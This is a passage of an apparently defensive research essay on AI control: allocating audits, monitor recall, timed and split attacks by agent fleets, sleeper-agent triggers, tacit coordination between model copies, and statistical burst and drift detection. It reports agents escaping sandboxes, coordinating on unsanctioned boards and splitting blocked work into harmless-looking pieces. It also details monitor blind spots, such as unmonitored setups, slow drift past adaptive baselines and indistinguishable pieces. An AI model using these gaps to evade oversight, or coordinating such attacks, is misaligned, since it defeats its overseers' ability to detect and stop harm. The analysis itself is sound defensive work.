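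No other allocation has a lower worst case, since moving even one audit to the low-stakes tasks would raise the expected loss on the high-stakes ones above 10. In general, the defender chooses a maximum acceptable expected loss L and audits each task with probability 1 − L/c, where c is the loss from an unaudited attack on that task. Tasks with c below L get no audits. The defender then lowers L until the budget runs out. The returns shrink quickly. The first 900 audits cut the worst case from 100 to 10, but another 900 would cut it only to about 9, because the company would also have to start auditing the 9,000 low-stakes tasks.

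The result assumes that audits catch every attack they check and happen before the action. With 80% recall, the 900 audits would stop only 72% of attacks on costly tasks, and the worst case would be 28. If the audits came after the action, they wouldn't reduce the loss from a single attack.

Audits are also not interchangeable. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) deals with auditors who can each examine only some of the targets, for instance because they lack the expertise or authority, and it counts automated log analysis among the resources to allocate. If only 500 of the company's 900 audits could go to costly tasks, the worst case would be 50, however it used the other 400. Training or hiring reviewers for the costly tasks would then help more than adding audits of the cheap ones.

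The defender must also decide how thorough each audit should be. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies an inspector who divides imperfect inspections between two parties. If each additional hour improves detection more than the one before, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it. If each additional hour improves detection less, the inspector should divide the effort between both. Suppose a reviewer has two transcripts and time for two quick readings or one long one. If a quick reading catches 20% of attacks and a long one 60%, it is better to read one randomly chosen transcript at length, because an attack in either transcript then has a 30% chance of being caught, compared with 20% under two quick readings. If the figures are 50% and 70%, two quick readings are better, with a 50% chance compared with 35%. Long agent transcripts may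 well favor the single long reading, because a reviewer often has to understand the whole task before anything looks wrong.

### When cheap harms add up

An attacker who strikes only once gains little from the low-stakes tasks. But if the company uses all 900 audits on high-stakes tasks, it will never notice an attacker who keeps striking the low-stakes ones. If all 9,000 low-stakes tasks are attacked, the loss is 90,000.

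A few audits make a large difference if the first catch lets the company stop everything. If the company audits each task of a given kind with probability q, the attacker succeeds (1 − q)/q times on average before the first catch. That is 99 times when q is 1%, and about ten when q is 9%. The table compares four ways of dividing the 900 audits, assuming the attacker always makes the choice that is worst for the company.

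| Audits of costly tasks | Audits of cheap tasks | Expected loss from a single attack | Expected loss from attacks until the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 810 | 91 | 1,011 |
| 900 | 0 | 10 | about 90,000 |
| 800 | 100 | 20 | 890 |
| 380 | 520 | 62 | 163 |

The even split in the first row is a poor choice against either attacker. The last row has almost the lowest possible loss from repeated attacks, but it fails to stop 62% of single attacks on costly tasks. Moving 100 audits to the cheap tasks, as in the third row, lowers the loss from repeated attacks by a factor of a hundred and raises the loss from a single attack from 10 to 20. Most companies would probably want a split close to this, unless they couldn't recover from a single attack on a costly task.

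These calculations assume an attacker who can choose among all the tasks, such as a person who decides what to ask an AI system to do. An AI instance is given its task and can choose only whether to misbehave in it. But if all copies of a model behaved well in cheap tasks and attacked in costly ones, the company would face the same problem as with an attacker who picks the targets.

### Auditing what looks harmless

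The company also needs to audit some of the low-damage tasks because it may have misjudged them. If attacks on ten of the 9,000 would really do damage of 100 each, and the attacker knows which ten, the worst case under the 900-to-0 allocation is 100, the same as with no audits.

Transcripts with low monitor scores raise the same problem. Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts learn how many flags are wrong, but nothing about the harmful transcripts the monitor missed. In the example with ten million transcripts, they might confirm 8 harmful ones among the flags. The monitor's recall would be 80% if there were 10 harmful transcripts in total and 0.8% if there were 1,000, and reviewers couldn't tell which from the flagged transcripts alone.

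A random sample of low-scoring transcripts can narrow this down somewhat. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 audits found nothing, there could still be as many as 10,000 harmful transcripts among the ten million. Showing that the monitor had missed at most 8, and so had a recall of at least half, would take about 3.75 million clean audits. Random audits therefore can't give a useful estimate of recall for very rare attacks. They are much better at exposing a common kind of misbehaviour that the monitor misses altogether. If it occurs in one of every 500 low-scoring transcripts, 3,000 perfect audits will find six cases on average and will find none only about once in 400 tries.

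The defender can learn more from the same number of audits by sampling some groups of transcripts at a higher rate than others and correcting for the difference afterwards. Suppose the monitor scored 90,000 transcripts just below the threshold and 9.9 million far below it. The company audits one in 100 of the near misses and one in 10,000 of the rest, which comes to 1,890 audits. Each harmful transcript found among the near misses then stands for 100, so finding three suggests that the monitor missed about 300 in that group. A harmful transcript found in the other group would stand for 10,000. The overall estimate is very rough because a single find there would change it so much, but the company would still want to know about that transcript.

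Planted test attacks measure recall more precisely, but only for the kinds of attack that someone has thought of. Random audits can find other kinds. Ideally, reviewers should not know which transcripts come from the random sample, since they may read a transcript less carefully if they know the monitor didn't flag it.

### What the companies do

By its own account in March 2026, OpenAI spent heavily on the monitor for its internal coding agents. It said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor had access to everything the agent had seen, done and written in its reasoning.

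OpenAI's system raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of transcripts, or at most one per 10,000. Anthropic's output-only monitor flags 1.2%, more than a hundred times as much, but that figure is based on a first score, while OpenAI's counts only alerts that had already reached a certain severity. The weekly workloads are much closer. A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, and Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts. Both companies may have set their thresholds to suit what their staff can handle, in which case neither number measures how much misbehaviour there is.

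The two companies' coverage differs more. The 0.1% of coding traffic that OpenAI did not monitor came mainly from custom or local setups. That would still be tens of thousands of transcripts out of tens of millions, and an attacker who could choose where to act would choose those setups. Anthropic monitors only a sample of much of its traffic. It samples 25% of actions in common scaffolds and 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use. At those rates, a perfect monitor working alone would catch its first attack, on average, on the fourth attempt in the common scaffolds and on the 500th in the other tool-use traffic. Against repeated attacks, this split makes sense only if each attack in the other traffic does less than about a hundredth of the damage of one in a common scaffold. That may be true, but we can't tell from the sampling rates alone. Anthropic also samples 0.02% of all traffic,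 so that no kind of traffic goes entirely unexamined.

A coverage figure also depends on what the company counts as traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) studied the system as it stood in July 2026, with access to OpenAI's code and staff. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the resulting estimates that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that reached OpenAI's stronger models through another internal route, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. Both the 99.9% and the 99.2% exclude the cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI's agents broke out of that month, where the monitors weren't running.

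OpenAI has since extended its requirements, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra-class models, which may have critical cyber capabilities, the requirement covers every use with tools. The company's goal, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. It is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, which is one way to keep measuring recall.

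This is risk-weighted allocation, with the model's capability as the measure of risk. Capability is a reasonable measure, and it is easier to apply than an estimate of how much damage an attack on each task would do. But it can misclassify a less capable model that has access to something valuable, so the broader goal of covering every model that has tools matters too.

OpenAI now also pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes a correct alert less likely to sit unread, but a false alarm can now stop an experiment as well as take up a reviewer's time. With more than a thousand false alarms for each correct one, as in the example at the start of this section, such a rule would halt research. It can work only if earlier tiers remove nearly all the false alarms, and each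 of those tiers will also discard some real attacks.

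## Attacks timed to happen at once

A rule that pauses an activity after 30 minutes helps only if the attack is still going on then. When many AI instances act at the same moment, the damage may be complete before anyone opens the alert.

In the earlier example, a defender examines 1% of tasks with 80% recall and so has a 0.8% chance of catching any one attempt. The chance of catching at least one of 125 attempts is 63%, whether they come one a day or all at the same time. But if they come one a day and the first catch stops the rest, only about 79 take place on average, compared with all 125 if they come at the same time.

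Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the response delay. The table gives the average number of the 125 attempts that take place.

| Timing of the attempts | Response delay of one hour | Response delay of five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 79 | 79 |
| Evenly over five hours | 94 | 80 |
| Evenly over one hour | 125 | 85 |
| All at once | 125 | 125 |

The damage is the rate of attack multiplied by the time until the defender stops it. That time consists of the wait for the first attempt that the defender will catch, plus the response delay. If instances make λ attempts an hour, and the defender has sampling rate q, recall r and a response delay of D hours, the average number of attempts is

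λ × (1/(λqr) + D) = 1/(qr) + λD

as long as the attacker has enough instances to keep going. In the example, 1/(qr) is 125. With one attempt an hour and a delay of one hour, λD is only 1, so the defender gains most by catching attempts sooner. With 1,000 attempts a minute, λD is 60,000. A perfect monitor that examined every task would then prevent just 124 of about 60,000 attempts.

### How instances could choose the same moment

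A person with many accounts can time an attack by sending all the requests at noon. AI instances acting on their own would need some way to settle on the same moment.

AI instances could time an attack by sending each other messages, and there is evidence of this. In the July 2026 break-in, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board, according to METR (2026), and OpenAI quotes posts there telling other agents to hold or to go. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's also posted 18,000 messages on a public German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. When the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents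 Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. A company that blocks the obvious channels may therefore still leave others open.

Messages give the defender something to find before the attack. Suppose each of the 125 instances has to read an instruction to wait for noon, and the monitor is as likely to detect that instruction as the attack itself. The defender then has the same 63% chance of a catch before any damage is done, provided someone audits the transcripts that morning.

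Instances that all respond to the same date or event can attack at once without exchanging messages. In the best-known experiment on this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models against examples of their bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the trigger, so they looked safe in tests but were still dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces it.

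Later researchers have looked for signs of such triggers inside a model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines a model trained to print a hostile phrase whenever a certain word appeared. The researchers used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations down into simpler features. The trigger word and part of the hostile output interacted much more strongly than ordinary words did, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger. This is promising because a defender usually won't have such examples either. But the model was small, with 33 million parameters, and the researchers tested it on text that contained the trigger. A defender who never gives the model an input with the triggering date or event would have no unusual interaction to measure.

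The dormant instruction can also be stored outside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a company that runs the same agent on developers' laptops and in its cloud administration. A shared memory record or add-on contains a hidden rule. The agents work normally for months, until an ordinary-looking email activates the rule in every agent that reads it. Replacing the model would not remove the rule. Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of the whole sequence up to August 5, 2026, though researchers had demonstrated the separate parts.

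Such a rule could also spread from agent to agent. Matsuoka's worked example, which uses assumed rates, has two classes of agents. The rule would die out if it spread only within either class, but the classes also pass it to each other, so the number of newly affected agents grows by about 9% each round. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store cuts the growth factor from 1.092 to 0.381, so 100 newly affected agents would lead to 38 more, then 15, then 6.

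Developers can test for a date trigger fairly easily by giving a model the same tasks with different dates. Event triggers are much harder to test for, because the trigger may be a combination of topics or a tool available only in one company's setup.

### Coordination without a signal

Copies of one model might also pick the same moment because they reason alike. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make matching choices without communicating. If two people each have to name a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if they match, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called a choice that stands out to everyone a *focal point*. Noon, midnight and New Year's Day are obvious focal points for choosing a time.

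*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measured the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When simply asked to pick an answer, models matched each other more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, they matched about as often as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly less often on the Nottingham ones, where the answers depended more on culture. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes hurt. One model often wrote a long argument and then chose whichever option came first in a randomly ordered list.

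These were harmless questions with a fixed set of answers, and the models had no other task. The results make it plausible that copies of a model could agree on a time without communicating, but they don't show that all the copies would choose the same time, and a timed attack depends on that. Suppose 1,000 instances each plan to delete a different firm's archive on the same day. Of these, 600 choose noon, and the other 400 are spread evenly over the other 23 hours. Two randomly chosen instances would then choose the same hour 37% of the time. About 17 instances delete an archive in the first hour after midnight. If the defender monitors everything with 80% recall and needs an hour to respond, the attack ends after about 19 deletions on average, long before noon. Even with a 0.8% chance of catching each attempt, the defender has a nearly 80% chance of catching at least one by 11 a.m., early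 enough to stop the noon deletions.

An instance that gains nothing by attacking alone also has reason to attack only if it expects the others to join in. Game theorists call this problem a stag hunt, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version among its tests. Two players get 4 points each if both choose the risky option, and a player who chooses it alone gets nothing. The safe option gives 3 points if the other player chooses the risky one and 2 otherwise. The risky option therefore has the higher expected score only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to choose it too. Copies of one model might be confident of that, since each could expect the others to reach the same conclusion. The study found that models from different providers and generations differ in how they cooperate, so instances of different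 models may have less reason to be confident. Nobody has shown that instances would reason this way about an attack.

### Limiting what can happen at once

No response is fast enough to stop a simultaneous attack, so the strongest defences work before any harm is done. One is to hold irreversible actions until a person approves them. If 1,000 requests arrive at noon, each to delete a different archive, reviewers see them before any archive is deleted.

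Holding actions for approval takes reviewers' time and slows work. If a fleet takes 10,000 irreversible actions a day and each approval takes two minutes, the company needs more than 40 full-time reviewers. Reviewers may also stop reading requests closely after approving hundreds of routine ones. It makes sense to hold only a few kinds of action, such as deleting a whole archive or sending a large amount of data outside the company.

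For deletions, a company can often get the same protection more cheaply by making the action reversible. If deleted archives stay in storage for 30 days, a response delay of an hour does little harm. This only works if the agents can't delete the stored copies. Matsuoka warns that agents with access to the backups could destroy them along with the originals, or restore a backup that still contains the hidden instruction. Reversal also does not help once private data has left the company.

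Another defence is to limit how often the whole fleet can take an action. A shared limit of 20 deletions an hour would allow about 20 in the first hour, by which time the company could have stopped the rest. However well the instances coordinate, the most they could delete is the hourly limit multiplied by the number of hours the company takes to respond. A limit of one deletion per instance per day would not protect the archives, because each of the 1,000 instances needs only one.

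Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop. Hemingway recommends controls that cover the whole fleet, with a shared record of what the agents have done. They should also *fail closed*, meaning that a fault in the control blocks the agents. But a fault in the shared record could then halt every agent in the company. The limit also delays legitimate work. If 300 customers' contracts end on the same day, the last of their archives will wait 15 hours for deletion. A spending ceiling is easier to set up but less useful here, since deleting an archive may cost almost nothing.

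Companies can also release a new model to a few instances first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not shown. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. A staggered release makes most users wait longer for improvements, including security fixes. It works well against behaviour that appears soon after release, but poorly against a date trigger. If the trigger date is in December, a model released to 1% of instances in September and to the rest in October will behave well throughout the rollout.

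A fleet that uses several models is better protected against a trigger hidden in one of them. If half the archive instances run a different model, the trigger affects 500 archives instead of 1,000. Aharon and colleagues' results suggest that tacit coordination would also be weaker. But the company has to test and maintain two models, and may use the less suitable one for half its work. Mixing models also doesn't protect against a hidden rule in a memory store that both models read.

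### Telling an attack from a busy hour

A defender can look for bursts without judging whether any single action is harmful. Suppose a fleet deletes an average of two archives every ten minutes, at random times. The chance of 12 or more deletions in a given ten minutes is about one in 730,000. If the defender set an alarm at 12 deletions and checked the 144 separate ten-minute periods in each day, a false alarm would occur about once in 14 years.

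But a burst from 9:03 to 9:13 might be split between two of those periods and go unnoticed. The defender should therefore check every ten-minute window, including overlapping ones. The highest count in any window is called a *scan statistic*, and epidemiologists use similar methods to look for clusters of disease. Checking more windows makes false alarms more likely, so a threshold of 12 now produces one about every 600 days, and a threshold of 10 would produce one about every 23 days.

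An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it only by slowing down. At no more than 11 deletions in any ten minutes, 1,000 deletions take at least 15 hours, even if nobody else deletes anything. That leaves time for the first catch to stop most of them. But if all 1,000 come in the same second, the alarm comes too late unless the system also holds every deletion from the twelfth onwards. The test also works only if the defender counts the right kind of action. A thousand instances that each do something different might not push any one count over its threshold.

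Real activity is much less even than this example assumes. Scheduled jobs start on the hour, companies delete old records at the end of the month, and thousands of customers may react to the same news. After an outage, programs retry their failed requests all at once. The defender can set a higher threshold for times that are usually busy, but this makes noon or the end of the month a better time to attack.

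Software updates are another innocent cause of bursts. In December 2024, a newly deployed service for collecting performance data set off a failure in hundreds of OpenAI's computing clusters and brought down ChatGPT for hours, as Efficient Ops' *What Caused OpenAI's Massive Outage?* recounts. During another outage in June 2025, OpenAI had to halt its background updates and reinstall the affected servers. When a burst appears, it therefore makes sense to check what the company has just changed. A recent update doesn't rule out an attack, though, because a new version of a model may also set one off.

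### How quickly companies can respond

OpenAI has published more response times than other developers, though most of them are targets. In March 2026, the company said that it sent higher-severity alerts from its internal coding agents for human review within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes small classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word and pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same two half-hour periods. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

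A decision to pause also has to take effect. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the company's research workloads and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the output if it goes down. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that had not led to the expected stop as one reason for OpenAI to revise its procedures.

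If each step takes its full time, the delay is just over an hour, and people's decisions account for up to half of it. A response that slow would stop none of 125 attempts spread over an hour. The 35-second stop is useful mainly when the alert comes early or the harm takes a while, as it does when copying a large set of files. Even then, stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop a command already running on another computer.

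Automatic pauses could remove the wait for a person, and OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Whether automatic pauses are worthwhile depends on the share of alerts that are real. If a false alarm costs $100,000 in lost work and a pause during a real attack prevents $20 million in damage, pausing automatically saves money when more than about one alert in 200 is real. It would lose money in the previous section's first example, which had more than a thousand false alarms for each real attack. A company can lower the cost of false alarms by pausing only the kind of action that caused the alert, such as archive deletions.

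Pauses can also cause problems. In one incident, several of OpenAI's models returned errors or slow replies for about 30 minutes. OpenAI traced the problem to an interaction between the automated systems that assign computing capacity to models, after a circuit breaker had paused some of their scheduling. A burst detector could flag simultaneous errors across many models as a coordinated attack, and an automatic response might then pause even more of the system.

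## Attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, and how weak evidence adds up

In a split attack, each transcript looks harmless on its own, so a company may find nothing as recognisable as a deletion to count or pause. An agent can split a task without a human planner. OpenAI has reported one that divided blocked work into smaller steps. Makins, Angelini and colleagues at AISI found in *Multi-Agent AI Control* (2026) that per-agent monitors become less likely to catch any of the attackers as more agents act jointly.

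How well a defender can do depends on how much evidence each piece contains. Sometimes the pieces contain none, and then a better per-context monitor can't help. More often, each piece probably contains a little evidence, which can add up to a lot across many pieces.

### Pieces that look exactly like ordinary traffic

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on monitors that receive one piece at a time. The proof is short. For every text x that such a monitor might receive, it has some probability f(x) of raising a flag. Let a(x) be the share of attack pieces that consist of the text x, and b(x) the share of harmless messages that do. The monitor's recall is the sum of f(x)a(x) over all texts, and its false-positive rate is the sum of f(x)b(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

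recall − false-positive rate = sum of f(x) × (a(x) − b(x))

If attack pieces and harmless messages have the same distribution, a(x) equals b(x) for every text x and the sum is zero. A monitor that flags 5% of harmless messages then also flags 5% of attack pieces, which is no better than flagging messages at random. This holds however the monitor produces f(x), so it applies to a human expert or a future model as much as to a small classifier.

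If attack pieces and harmless messages have slightly different distributions, a monitor maximizes the gap between its recall and its false-positive rate by flagging exactly the texts that are more common among attack pieces. The gap is then the sum of the differences in frequency for those texts, which statisticians call the *total variation distance*. Suppose 32% of attack pieces mention a password, compared with 30% of harmless messages, and there is no other difference. The distance is 0.02, so no monitor's recall can be more than two percentage points above its false-positive rate.

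The limit doesn't apply to a monitor that receives several pieces together. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time but always match each other. Someone who watches only one of them can't tell it from an ordinary fair coin. Watching both for ten tosses reveals the link, because they match every time, and two ordinary coins would do that only about once in a thousand tries.

### What monitors recover from the assembled whole

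Hu and Wang tested this on attacks whose pieces became a harmful program only after an AI system put them together. They mostly report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. A monitor that scores below 0.5 tends to rank harmless cases as more suspicious than attacks.

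In one test, the researchers used an existing detector from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on AI agents that use tools. Splitting the attacks did little by itself to weaken the detector, which still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on single pieces. When each piece also looked harmless, the pieces contained nothing the detector could use, and its AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Joining the pieces into one long text didn't help, but a monitor that checked whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into one object had an AUROC of 1.

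Another monitor learned only from harmless traffic. It scored the combined text, mainly by how much it resembled program code, and had a mean AUROC of 0.874. This is encouraging for a monitor trained without examples of attacks, but it would be less useful than that figure suggests. At a false-positive rate of 5% it caught only 25% of attacks, and at 1% it caught 6%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no company could use because they would flag a third or a half of harmless traffic.

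This test is also weaker evidence for the limit than the AgentDojo one. The per-piece monitor that Hu and Wang used for comparison did no better than chance because it was the wrong monitor for these pieces. They still contained recognisable code, and a different per-piece monitor that looked for code had an AUROC of 1. An AUROC near 0.5 may only mean that nobody has yet found how the pieces differ from harmless traffic, whereas a high AUROC proves that they do differ.

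When the harmless traffic was real coding work, the AUROC of the monitor that looked for code dropped to 0.090, so it rated the harmless code as more suspicious than the attack about 91% of the time. A stricter version had an AUROC of 0.956 when the pieces formed a program, but 0.406 when they formed a harmful written instruction. Many of the split attacks that worry companies contain no code, such as piecing together an organisation chart from innocent questions.

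In a set of 50 split attacks, a monitor that received every piece but had no instructions for decoding them stopped none. The researchers then used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to work out what the pieces might form. It flagged a possible hidden purpose in 76% of the attacks, but also in 34% of the harmless cases, and its reconstructions were good enough to stop only six attacks. A monitor given the decoding instructions stopped all 50. The researchers describe this result as a ceiling on what is possible, since a real defender wouldn't have those instructions.

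These experiments used three pieces in a single run, and the harmful programs were all of the same broad kind. The proof is general, but the experiments can't show how often real attackers produce pieces that are indistinguishable from ordinary traffic. Producing such pieces is probably hard, because the attacker has to match the distribution of harmless messages without access to most of them.

Pieces that leave a trace can be easy to catch. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran a similar attack on groups of agents and monitored each run in progress. Their detector flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks before the pieces came together, typically with twelve steps of the run left, and raised false alarms on about 1% of clean runs. But the detector relied heavily on superficial features of the pieces. When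 the researchers removed those features, the alarms came later, and a detector trained in one environment performed much worse in another.

The same weakness can make a benchmark misleading. Hu and Wang built a classifier that used only the length of each transcript, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on R-Judge, a collection of agent transcripts for testing safety monitors. A company that tested a monitor on such data might credit it with recognising harm when the monitor was mostly responding to length.

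### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a monitor gives every piece a suspicion score. Scores of harmless pieces follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores of attack pieces follow the same curve shifted up by 0.3. Scoring pieces individually gives an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and catches only 2% of attack pieces.

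Now suppose the defender knows that 100 pieces belong together and adds up their scores. The 100 small shifts add up to 30. The random variation also grows, but more slowly, because high and low scores partly cancel. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of 100, or 10. The shift is therefore three standard deviations instead of 0.3, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate catches 75% of such groups.

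Adding n scores multiplies the shift, measured in standard deviations, by √n. At this false-positive rate, the defender needs about 60 pieces for an even chance of catching the attack and about 175 for a 95% chance. If each piece leaked half as much, the defender would need four times as many. An attacker who divides a task into more pieces may therefore gain less than expected, since each piece must leak a good deal less to make up for the larger number. If the pieces leak nothing, the shift stays at zero however many there are.

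The defender gains all this by knowing which pieces belong together. If the same 100 pieces are mixed with 900 harmless ones, the total shift is still 30, but the extra harmless scores raise the standard deviation of the sum to about 32. The test then catches 8% of attacks.

A simpler rule, which flags a group if any single piece in it exceeds the threshold, works badly here. A company in effect uses this rule when it runs a per-context monitor on every transcript and suspends an account after one flag. With 100 pieces and a 1% false-positive rate for each, the rule flags 88% of attack groups but also 63% of harmless ones, because each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. Hu and Wang make the same point with a bound. Unless the individual pieces contain more evidence, such a rule can catch more attacks mainly by raising more false alarms.

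| Rule | Attack groups flagged | Harmless groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 100 pieces exceeds the 1% threshold | 88% | 63% |
| Any of 100 pieces exceeds a much higher threshold | 3% | 1% |
| Sum of the 100 scores | 75% | 1% |
| Sum of the 100 scores and 900 harmless ones | 8% | 1% |

Adding up the scores of all the pieces catches about 25 times as many attacks as looking for a single suspicious piece, when both methods have the same false-positive rate for the whole group.

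These figures assume that the scores are independent, which they often won't be in practice. A customer who works in network security, for example, will get slightly raised scores on nearly everything, and these don't average out. Suppose the scores within a harmless group have a correlation of just 0.05. The standard deviation of the sum of 100 scores is then about 24 instead of 10. If the defender keeps the old threshold, the test flags 17% of harmless groups. If the defender raises the threshold to bring that rate back to 1%, the test catches 14% of attacks, and even with an unlimited number of pieces it would catch only about 16%.

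One remedy is to compare each customer's score with that customer's past scores, so that the security engineer's usual score counts as zero. This removes most of the correlation, but it can't be done for a newly opened account, which has no history.

### Small shifts over time

To add up the 100 scores, the defender has to know where the group starts and ends. Usually, though, an account or agent behaves normally for a while and then changes at an unknown time. If the defender adds up all the scores since the account opened, months of harmless work dilute the recent change, much as the 900 harmless pieces did.

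The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution for factories in 1954, to detect when a machine starts to drift out of adjustment. His *cumulative sum test*, often shortened to CUSUM, keeps a running total S. After each new score x, it updates the total to

S = max(0, S + x − k)

and it raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the defender wants to detect. Harmless scores average less than k, so they pull the total down, but it never falls below zero. An account therefore can't build up credit through a long period of good behaviour. With k at 0.15, scores of 0.5, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 would take the total from 0 to 0.35, back to 0, then to 0.75 and 1.2.

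For a shift of 0.3, a threshold of about 19 gives one false alarm per 10,000 harmless tasks on average. Once the shift begins, the test raises an alarm after about 115 tasks. Checking each score separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 3,200 tasks.

However, Page's test is poor at catching a single blatant act. Suppose one task scores on average four standard deviations above normal, with the usual random variation, and all the others are harmless. The test on single scores catches it 61% of the time. Page's test almost always misses it, because the task adds only about 4 to a total that has to reach 19 to raise an alarm, and the total then drifts back towards zero.

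The test also needs a reliable baseline for normal behaviour, and AI agents change for legitimate reasons. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated groups of agents that learned from each other while some of the correct answers changed. When the baseline was fixed at the start, the monitor kept raising false alarms as the agents learned. Updating the baseline to follow the last 200 rounds mostly stopped them. The researchers then had one agent gradually replace its answers with a planted phrase. The monitor with the moving baseline detected the replacement when it took ten rounds, but mostly missed it when it took 800. In the slow case, the other agents' accuracy fell gradually and stayed down.

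Page's test has the same problem if its baseline moves. In the example above, suppose the defender estimates each account's normal score from its last 200 tasks. When the shift of 0.3 begins, harmful tasks start to enter the baseline, and after 200 tasks the shifted behaviour counts as normal. On average, the running total rises by only about 7.5 before falling again, far short of 19.

Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow change can always evade their kind of adaptive baseline, and they conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every attacker. That seems plausible if the monitor has only the scores. But a company has other information, so it could keep the baseline fixed until someone has audited a sample of recent tasks and found a good reason for the change in scores, such as a new project. This would use part of the audit budget, but far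 less than auditing every alarm.

### A few weak signals among many

Page's test follows one account over time. A provider may also want to know whether a small share of a million accounts is taking part in an attack when no single account stands out.

The statistician John Tukey illustrated the problem to his students in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level. If there were no real effects, chance alone would produce 12.5 significant tests on average. Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, and called this *higher criticism*, after a school of biblical scholarship.

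Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned the idea into a general test. For N tests and a significance level α, they calculate

√N × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

For the psychologist, this comes to about −0.4. Donoho and Jin calculate it for every level in a wide range and take the highest value, so the defender doesn't have to know in advance whether to look for many slightly high scores or a few very high ones.

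Donoho and Jin's later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), includes a simulation of a million tests, of which 0.1% have their scores shifted up by two standard deviations. In AI monitoring, this would correspond to an attack using a thousand out of a million accounts. About 233 harmless accounts would score above 3.5 by chance, typically varying by about 15. The attack adds about 67 more, an excess of 4.4 times the usual variation. Because the test searches many score levels, it needs a higher threshold than a single test would. In the review's simulations without any signals, a version that ignores the very smallest p-values exceeded about 4 only 1% of the time. The attack would exceed that threshold on average, and the simulated results with and without signals were well separated.

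The simpler methods do worse here. With a 1% false-positive rate, adding up all million scores would detect the attack 37% of the time, because the harmless accounts' scores obscure those of the thousand attacking accounts. Looking only at the highest score would detect it about 15% of the time, because a few harmless accounts out of a million score very high by chance.

There is a limit to how rare and weak the signals can be before no test can find them. To describe it, Donoho and Jin write the share of involved accounts as N^(−β) and the size of the shift as √(2r ln N). A larger β means a rarer signal, and a larger r means a stronger one. For very large N, detection is possible only if r is greater than

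- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, or
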